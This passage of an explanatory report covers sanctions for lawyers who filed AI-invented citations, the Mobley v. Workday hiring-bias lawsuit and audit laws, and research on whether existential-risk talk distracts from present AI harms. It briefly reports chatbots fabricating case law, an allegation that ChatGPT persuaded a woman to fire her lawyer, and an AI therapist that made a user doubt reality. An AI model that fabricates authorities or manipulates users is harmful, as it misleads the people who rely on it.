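ChatGPT's share is about half in both counts. That is no higher than its popularity would suggest, since 63% of the Texas attorneys who used AI named it as one of their tools. The numbers don't show that ChatGPT makes up more than its competitors do. They also show that a firm can't solve the problem by banning chatbots and buying a specialised product.

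### Fines, suspensions and candour

American courts have responded very differently to similar errors. The table lists some of the best-known penalties for lawyers, based on Vaquill's summaries of the rulings.

| Case | Penalty | Conduct that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | $5,000 | The lawyers defended the fake cases when challenged. |
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served | The lawyer found the problem before a hearing, kept quiet and falsely blamed an intern. |
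| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | About $110,000 | A correction deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that rested on them. |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, 2026 | $2,500 | The lawyer was not forthcoming, and the court said that candour would probably have reduced the penalty. |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court | The lawyers asked to correct the filing without disclosing that they had used AI. |

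Most lawyers in the database faced milder consequences. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 American lawyer cases and a professional sanction in 116. The median amount was $3,000, and the largest amounts often include the other side's legal fees. In Illinois, for example, a court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that had discovered their fake citations.

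Some courts impose no penalty. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit bankruptcy appeal in which one judge wanted to punish a lawyer for an "astonishing number" of false citations, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care. By contrast, a federal judge removed a lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

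Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers whose filings contain AI errors still win because they were right about the main issue (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

### New rules for lawyers and judges

American lawyers were already responsible for what they signed. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued a formal opinion applying existing duties to AI, and some states have since made the duty to check more explicit. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require that filings include a verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. Demir reports that Texas and the State Bar of California have proposed similar duties. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a special certificate about AI use across its whole region but decided against it.

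Signing another form won't help much if the signer wrongly believes the citations are real. An explicit rule might help people without a lawyer more than lawyers, because it warns them of a danger lawyers should already know about.

In June 2025, England's High Court ruled on two cases together in *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases for a homeless man challenging a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on the client's own legal research, and 18 of the 45 cited cases didn't exist. The judges referred both lawyers to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings. They warned that future offenders could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation. They also said guidance alone was not enough and told the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms to take practical steps.

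A crown prosecutor nevertheless cited an imaginary case to the same court in 2026. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian, which understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Lawyers can now come across AI-written legal information without opening a chatbot, so a rule that applies only to deliberate use of AI would miss some AI errors.

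Rules for judges' own use of AI remain uneven. Neals turned his spoken ban into a written policy for clerks and interns, which would apply until the federal courts' administrative office issued definitive guidance. Wingate said he had introduced a new plan for reviewing drafts. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address invented output.

Judges also face different consequences. In the Mississippi case, the Fifth Circuit removed Wingate but imposed no sanction on him.

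### Do sanctions deter?

Vaquill counted 4 American cases involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to mid-October. The rise since *Mata* doesn't necessarily mean that sanctions failed to deter lawyers. Far more lawyers now use AI, and the number might have grown even faster without sanctions. Charlotin also began his search only in 2025, so he may have missed more of the earlier cases.

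The fall reported for 2026 isn't good evidence that sanctions work either. Penalties rose over the same period, but the technology may also have improved, and the totals can't show which caused the fall. Charlotin credits the technology, although ChatGPT models released up to 2025 did not improve steadily in a drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves is a rough test of whether sanctions were the main cause of the decline. Better models should help both groups, but professional discipline and most fines apply only to lawyers, so the lawyers' share of cases should fall if sanctions were the main cause. UNC Law Library reports 1,058 American cases at the start of June 2026, about 40% of them involving lawyers. Vaquill's October figures imply that Charlotin added about 434 cases in the following four months, of which around 164, or 38%,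 involved lawyers. This small change gives no sign of a large effect from sanctions, though the comparison could miss a modest one because the June percentage is rounded and some of the added cases are older.

Pfefferkorn suggested to Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. A larger fine could make firms invest in checking. But it can't directly influence someone who doesn't realise a citation might be false, and many of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample said they hadn't known AI could be wrong. The New Mexico lawyer said much the same three years after *Mata*.

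Five lawyers appeared more than once in that sample, including one with four cases in 30 days. Penalties seem not to have deterred them, though some of those filings may have predated the first penalty. Courts may have more influence over what lawyers do after somebody finds an error. A lawyer who has read *Fletcher* or *Lnu* knows that admitting the mistake quickly is likely to bring a lighter penalty than hiding it, and doing so also spares the other side some of the work.

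### People without lawyers

Many people who represent themselves do so because they can't afford a lawyer, and without a chatbot they may have no help at all. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that AI has improved access to justice and that the errors are an acceptable tradeoff. Pfefferkorn calls it a scandal that AI tools have worked so badly for so many of these people.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a March 2026 working paper by Shah and Levy, found that federal cases brought without a lawyer have become more common since generative AI appeared, according to a summary in the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina. It also found that these litigants file more documents and place a larger burden on the courts. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

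More filings could mean that people are bringing good claims they would once have dropped, or that they are pursuing hopeless ones for longer. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the results of similar litigants with and without AI, including what they won, what they paid and how long their cases took. They can't use Charlotin's database for this, because someone who used a chatbot successfully would never appear in it.

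Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that at least 24 Americans had received monetary sanctions after using AI to represent themselves, the largest for more than $66,000. Charlotin warned that invented citations were often only one reason for the penalty, and that many of these people also had a record of abusive lawsuits. The article also mentions an insurer that sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled.

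If the dismissed warehouse worker had no lawyer, a chatbot might help him file a valid claim for his unpaid overtime, or it might give him a fake case that damages his credibility before anyone considers the claim. He could look up each case for free on CourtListener. But *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that the lookup shows only that a case exists, not whether it supports him, and that the established services for checking whether a later court has overturned it require a paid subscription.

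## Lawsuits and official audits of hiring systems in use

Hiring has no equivalent of Charlotin's database, because low scores stay inside employers' software. Outsiders learn about hiring systems in use mostly when an applicant sues or a law makes employers publish test results. The best-known lawsuit was filed against the software company Workday nearly four years ago, and no court has decided whether its tools discriminate.

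### Selection rates and the four-fifths guideline

Many claims against hiring software rely on disparate impact, because it doesn't require applicants to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. They must show that a particular practice significantly disadvantaged a protected group. In race and sex cases, the employer can answer that the practice relates to the job and meets a business need. The applicants can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with a smaller disparity.

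Suppose half of the 400 applicants for the payroll job are men and half are women, and the thirty files the recruiter opens belong to 18 men and 12 women. The selection rates are 18/200 = 9% for men and 12/200 = 6% for women. The ratio between them is

6% / 9% ≈ 0.67

Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as a sign of adverse impact, so these numbers would need an explanation.

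The guideline is only a rule of thumb, and a small number of selections can fail it by chance. If sex made no difference to the ranking, luck would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. Ten such jobs, with a total of 180 men and 120 women selected, would have the same ratio, but luck would produce that result less than once in a thousand times. The guideline can also miss large disparities. Selection rates of 50% for men and 42% for women give a ratio of 0.84, which passes, yet 100,000 women would get 8,000 fewer interviews than the same number of men.

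A paired-name audit tests whether the name itself changed the decision. Selection rates compare real people whose qualifications may differ, so they show which group was selected less often but not why. A tool that marks down applicants for career gaps could treat every pair of names identically and still reject far more women than men. A tool can also favor some names while selecting each group at nearly the same rate. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred White names too consistently for chance to explain, but its acceptance rates of roughly 92% and 90% give a ratio of 0.98.

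### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday on 21 February 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He has a finance degree from Morehouse and has worked in finance, computer support and customer service. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites since 2017 and got none of them.

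Mobley sued Workday, the vendor, rather than the employers, so the court had to decide whether discrimination law covered Workday. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't allege enough to bring Workday within the law. He added detail, and that July, in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she let the main claims go ahead.

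Federal discrimination statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent when an employer hands it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the work. The maker of a spreadsheet would not be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out applicants over forty, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did play a part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

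Lin tested the argument with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool don't know this, so they don't intend to discriminate. If the law didn't cover the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed Mobley's other claims. She found that Workday was not an employment agency, because it didn't find candidates for employers, and that Mobley had alleged no facts showing that it meant to discriminate. He had also accused Workday of helping employers to break California law, but he hadn't alleged that any particular employer discriminated against him. Lin allowed him to rewrite only that claim. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin decided only that his remaining claims could proceed.

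Mobley's case rested partly on the timing of his rejections. One arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which Lin accepted as a plausible sign of automation. But a simple filter chosen by the employer, such as a work permit requirement, could also reject someone at that hour.

Mobley's 100 rejections are suggestive too, but less so than they may seem. In a later filing, the plaintiffs cited a Workday witness who put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had an independent 7.6% chance of success, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be 0.924¹⁰⁰, or roughly one in 2,700. With a 2% chance, which is easy to imagine for popular jobs,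 it would be about one in eight. Only a comparison across many applicants could show whether the tools treat a group worse.

### From one applicant to 15,000

Mobley then asked to bring the age claim on behalf of others. American age-discrimination law allows this through a collective action, which people must choose to join, whereas a class action can cover everyone who fits its definition.

Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) approved a collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Applicants qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and then either passed the result to the employer or rejected the application automatically. People whom an employer screened out purely by its own criteria don't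 qualify.

Workday objected that hundreds of millions of people might join, because employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the test she applied a "low bar". Passing it only allowed the plaintiffs to notify potential members.

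The case has since widened to include more plaintiffs, claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that the California claims could proceed even for people who live outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that she also let a disability claim proceed, which alleges that hiring software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

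In July 2026 Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Federal appeals courts in two other circuits have rejected such claims, so a later appeal could end the federal age claim without anyone deciding how the tools treat older people.

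The plaintiffs' lawyers have also slowed the case. In January 2026, a week before their class-action motion was due, they asked for six more months. Lin wrote, in an order published by Justia (2026), that their conduct raised "serious questions" about whether they could represent the group. They filed the motion on 14 September.

Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the class action, which Workday says would "sweep in millions of applicants". The other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the members could still sue individually, but a federal lawsuit is rarely worth what it costs over a single lost job.

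### Are the disputed tools language models?

The case concerns four products. Workday bought the company behind two of them, HiredScore, in 2024.

| Product | What it does |
|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" |
| Spotlight (HiredScore) | Measures how well an application fits the job |
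| Fetch (HiredScore) | Suggests past applicants to recruiters for open jobs |
| Workday Assessment Connector | Learns which candidates an employer disfavours, according to Mobley; only connects employers to other companies' tools, according to Workday |

Workday's November filings name only the first three as the challenged features.

In the 2024 and 2025 orders, Lin refers to artificial intelligence and machine learning but never calls any of these products a language model. The age claim goes back to 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. A language model can extract skills from a résumé, but so can older software. *Mobley* is therefore weak evidence about how aligned models behave. It is more relevant to who is legally responsible for them, because Lin's 2024 reasoning depends on the task an employer delegates, not the technology that performs it. A vendor that used Claude or GPT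 to reject applicants could face the same argument.

### Workday's defence and the missing data

Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes" and that its technology looks only at job qualifications. In its November filings, Workday also says that two different companies built the three challenged features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It argues that for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them.

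Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and offered no opinion on what caused the rejections. It adds that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applications fail everywhere. If a tool cut an older applicant's chance of an offer from 5% to 4%, the ratio would be exactly four-fifths, but applicants would still report almost nothing but rejections from both sets of employers. Detecting the difference would require success rates by age for a large number of applications.

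The plaintiffs have had trouble getting such data. The expert left out age because the data from Workday and others didn't include it. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its internal bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Some of Workday's customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for their applicant records, but Beeler also ruled that Workday didn't have to produce customers' records because it had no legal right to obtain them on demand.

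Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. Outsiders can't check this because of the privilege ruling. The ruling doesn't suggest that the tests went badly, since companies have ordinary reasons to keep legal advice private. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm's blog, advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays private too.

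### The Eightfold suit and the right to see a score

Applicants filed *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* against another vendor in California in January 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that they accuse Eightfold of profiling and scoring applicants without adequate disclosure. They sued on a different legal basis, consumer-reporting law, which is better known for regulating credit files and background checks.

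The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main federal statute, requires an employer to notify an applicant and get their permission before obtaining a report on them from a reporting agency. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy. The applicant can then dispute mistakes.

Under this theory, the plaintiffs don't have to show that the scores favoured any group or were wrong. But they must persuade the court that an applicant's score counts as a consumer report, which is a new use of an old law. Eightfold could argue that it only processes applications for employers and doesn't report on anyone.

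A win would help people discrimination law doesn't cover. The payroll clerk whose record showed a two-year career gap because of a parser error might get to see and correct the mistake before losing the job. Mills, writing on 25 November 2026, treats the case as still open and mentions no ruling.

### New York City's bias audits

Since 5 July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent audit of tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that they use such a tool.

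The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most-selected group, as in the payroll example. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them. It doesn't cover age or disability, so it would not have tested the age claim in *Mobley*. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and still comply, though a plaintiff's lawyer might use that ratio in a lawsuit.

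Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, mentions Stanford research which found that a tool can pass an audit in the aggregate and still systematically screen people out. This could happen, for example, when an audit averages over jobs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool advances 50 men and 30 women for the first, and 30 men and 50 women for the second. Overall it advances 40% of each sex, so the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 1, but the ratio for each job is 0.60.

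Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers judge for themselves whether a tool has enough influence for the law to apply. From outside, an employer that decides the law doesn't apply looks the same as one that ignores it.

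New York City relies on its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had received two complaints in that time. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected 75% of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

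The two complaints are therefore weak evidence of how many applicants had grounds to complain. To complain, an applicant had to know that a tool had scored her, know about the law, and reach an operator who knew where to send her. The 17 cases are only possible violations of the rules on audits and notices by employers, and they don't establish whether any tool discriminated.

Mills reports that the department has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, so penalties could start to matter. A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one $500 to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Thirty days of use could cost up to $500 + 29 × $1,500 = $44,000, which would be significant for a small firm but might not be for a large one.

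### Connecticut's rule on blaming the software

Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act on 27 May 2026. Since 1 October, an employer there can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by arguing that it used automated technology to make the decision. The rule covers tools whose score, rank or recommendation is a "substantial factor" in the decision, so it would include a language model that rates résumés.

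Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any American state. Its practical effect may be smaller than that suggests, because intent doesn't matter in a disparate-impact case, so blaming the AI was already a weak defense. The provision could help applicants more when an employer says it didn't know how its vendor's tool worked. It doesn't ban AI screening, and applicants still have to prove discrimination.

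The state's human-rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing, but good tests don't guarantee protection. An employer that wants credit for its tests will probably have to disclose them, though the privilege ruling in *Mobley* gives employers a reason to keep the results with their lawyers. Candidates must wait until October 2027 for the fuller notices, which will name the tool and describe the data it uses.

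### When many employers share one model

A vendor's mistakes can do a kind of harm that no single employer's selection rates reveal. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and a qualified person applies to all ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 20%. Among a million qualified people, independent errors would most likely shut out nobody, and the shared model would shut out 200,000. Yet every employer has the same error rate in both cases, and the average applicant gets two wrongful rejections out of ten.

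This can matter even if employers don't all use the same model. If five models served two employers each, and errors were independent between models, 0.2⁵ of qualified people, or 320 in a million, would be rejected by all ten employers.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that sharing a hiring algorithm can also hurt employers. In their mathematical model, two firms hire from the same pool, and each can use either its own evaluators or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet together they hire worse candidates than if both had used their own evaluators. This can happen because a good candidate overlooked by one firm's evaluators may still be chosen by the other's, while a second firm using the same algorithm repeats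 the first firm's mistake. The paper proves that this loss can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

In their 2022 paper *Picking on the Same Person*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure the effect. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the errors were independent. In the example with ten employers, the ratio is 0.2/0.2¹⁰, or nearly two million. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. Different systems built on one large pretrained model gave mixed results, depending on how the developers adapted it. So two vendors that use GPT won't necessarily reject the same applicants, especially if their prompts differ.

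Real employers fall somewhere between the extremes. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, according to Bot Mutiny, but of the roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, fewer than one in five had switched on a challenged feature. Those employers could configure the feature differently, and their recruiters could ignore it. Workday uses these points to argue that its customers' decisions don't belong in one lawsuit. If it is right, its tools are also less likely to shut the same person out everywhere. If the plaintiffs are right that a common component drives the results, the case for a joint lawsuit is stronger and the danger of shared errors is greater.

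Discrimination law covers shared errors only when they harm a protected group. If every employer's parser misreads the payroll clerk's dates in the same way, she could be rejected for all ten jobs even though each employer selects men and women at equal rates.

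## Does talk of existential risk distract from present harms?

Some critics of the AI industry argue that talk of existential risk from AI diverts attention and resources from harms AI causes now, such as failures in hiring and the courts. This distraction argument became common in 2023 after two public appeals. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published a letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

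### The argument in its supporters' words

Four researchers known for a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models replied to the March letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote, "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." They objected that the letter ignored exploited workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output.

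Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that company laboratories publish "pseudoscientific research reports that misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They listed present harms including wrongful arrests, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing and health care.

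A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial's complaint that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

In *Blog update*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) takes a milder view. He accepts that work against existential risk has important benefits but counts distraction among its harms. According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, he argues that companies can use the subject to look responsible while doing little about the harms they cause, and that politicians can use it to hide their own failures.

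Critics have suggested several ways that talk of existential risk could distract from present harms. One is by making those harms seem minor in comparison. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (BMJ, 2024) asks, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" Another is by competing with them for attention. Blake Richards and three co-authors argue in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people and institutions have finite attention and copy each other's choice of what to attend to. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, said that hypothetical risks distract from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

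### Premises and conclusion

Most of these statements appeared as opinion pieces, so Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the argument in a form that can be tested:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
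   - political leaders focus legislation on possible future developments.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The others list affiliations with universities, a business school and a military academy. Uuk's job is a reason to look closely at the evidence, though it doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

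Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry about extinction, which fits the dates, since ChatGPT came out six months before the extinction statement. They say there is no evidence that talk of extinction attracted investment, but they cite no study that looked for any.

They accept that executives are prominent in policy discussions, but point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement. They add that tobacco and energy executives dominated debates about their own industries by playing down risks. But we can't tell from the signatures whom a president listens to. Hanna and Bender note that AI executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and made voluntary commitments, which they call toothless.

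There is little evidence on either side about how companies frame the discussion. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature. They also note that whistleblowers alleged OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to risks. But any company has to respond to an embarrassment already in the news, and a company that silences its staff could still talk about extinction in public.

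Their best evidence concerns legislation. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. Britain's House of Lords told policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of extinction distract them from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. These examples show that some politicians kept working on present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

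Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise. They argue that attention isn't always fixed, so all four effects could occur without distracting anyone. They concede there may be some tradeoffs. For example, cleaning bias out of training data might do little to keep a far more capable system under control. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", which is weaker than calling it false.

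### Four things that could be crowded out

Talk of extinction could reduce public concern about present harms, or the research, money and legislative time devoted to them. Evidence about one of these effects doesn't settle the others. Crowding out is less likely in public concern than in budgets and legislative calendars. Somebody can start worrying about extinction without worrying any less about biased hiring, but money or hearing time spent on one problem can't also be spent on the other.

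*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar distinction. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, and notes that experiments on individuals don't settle whether this happens. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, also distinguishes individual opinions from the coalitions that influence policy. He has said that he was wrong about the distraction argument, and that campaigners on each kind of risk have often benefited from the other side's work even though they were reluctant to cooperate.

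Even a direct measure of attention can be read in two ways. Suppose a newspaper publishes 20 articles a month on present harms from AI and 5 on extinction, and a year later publishes 30 and 15. Coverage of present harms has grown by half, but its share has fallen from 80% to 67%. Someone who thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms would cite the falling share, while someone who disagrees would cite the growth. Neither number shows how many articles on present harms the newspaper would have published without the extra interest in extinction, which is what matters for the argument.

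### Three experiments with news headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on public concern. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers took the texts from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

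Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up probability and severity, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third and largest experiment used all three questions.

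The table shows how many points the extinction headlines added to the average rating. The adjusted p-values account for the many hypotheses the researchers tested (they registered 69 in advance).

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
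| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
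| Immediate risks, impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are also positive, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, though only one of the six remains significant after the adjustment.

The exception is the impact rating in the second experiment, which fell by 0.42 points. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result doesn't count as significant. But the adjustment, which is meant to keep researchers from reporting chance results as effects, also makes it easier to conclude that there is no effect. A result this close to the threshold therefore deserves more weight than the word "insignificant" suggests.

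The third experiment is therefore important, because it repeated the question with more people and found a rise of 0.11. The effect and its p-value imply a margin of error. A p-value of 0.45 puts the estimate about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is roughly 0.11/0.76 ≈ 0.145, and the 95% interval is

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.145 ≈ −0.17 to +0.39

A fall of 0.42 lies well outside that interval. The simple average of the two experiments is a fall of about 0.16 points on the ten-point scale. If extinction headlines lower this rating, the effect is probably small.

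Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the impact of both about the same. This is surprising, since extinction would be worse than any number of biased hiring decisions. Perhaps many participants gave both a high score, or did not take the question literally.

Reading five headlines once and answering questions soon afterwards is different from following the news for years. Participants came from a paid online panel that Hoes and Gilardi balanced by gender and political ideology, so they may not represent either country. The control group read nothing about AI, whereas an editor who runs an extinction story on the front page may be leaving out one about a biased screening tool. Comparing readers of extinction headlines with readers of headlines about immediate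 harms would better reflect that choice.

Ratings also don't require people to choose between risks. Someone could give biased hiring the same score before and after reading about extinction, but afterwards want Congress to deal with extinction first. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings, petition signatures and views on AI policy in the earlier experiments, but the main article reports only the ratings.

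Experiments on members of the public cannot show how editors, foundation officers or legislators respond, because people in those roles must allocate limited space, money and time. Hoes described the finding more cautiously than the article's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

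### Which warnings move people to act

Concern doesn't always lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

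Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

These results don't show that present harms always move people more than extinction does. Inequality, the theme closest to discrimination in hiring, also did poorly. One unusual message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the mental health score. The method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked theme might persuade many people.

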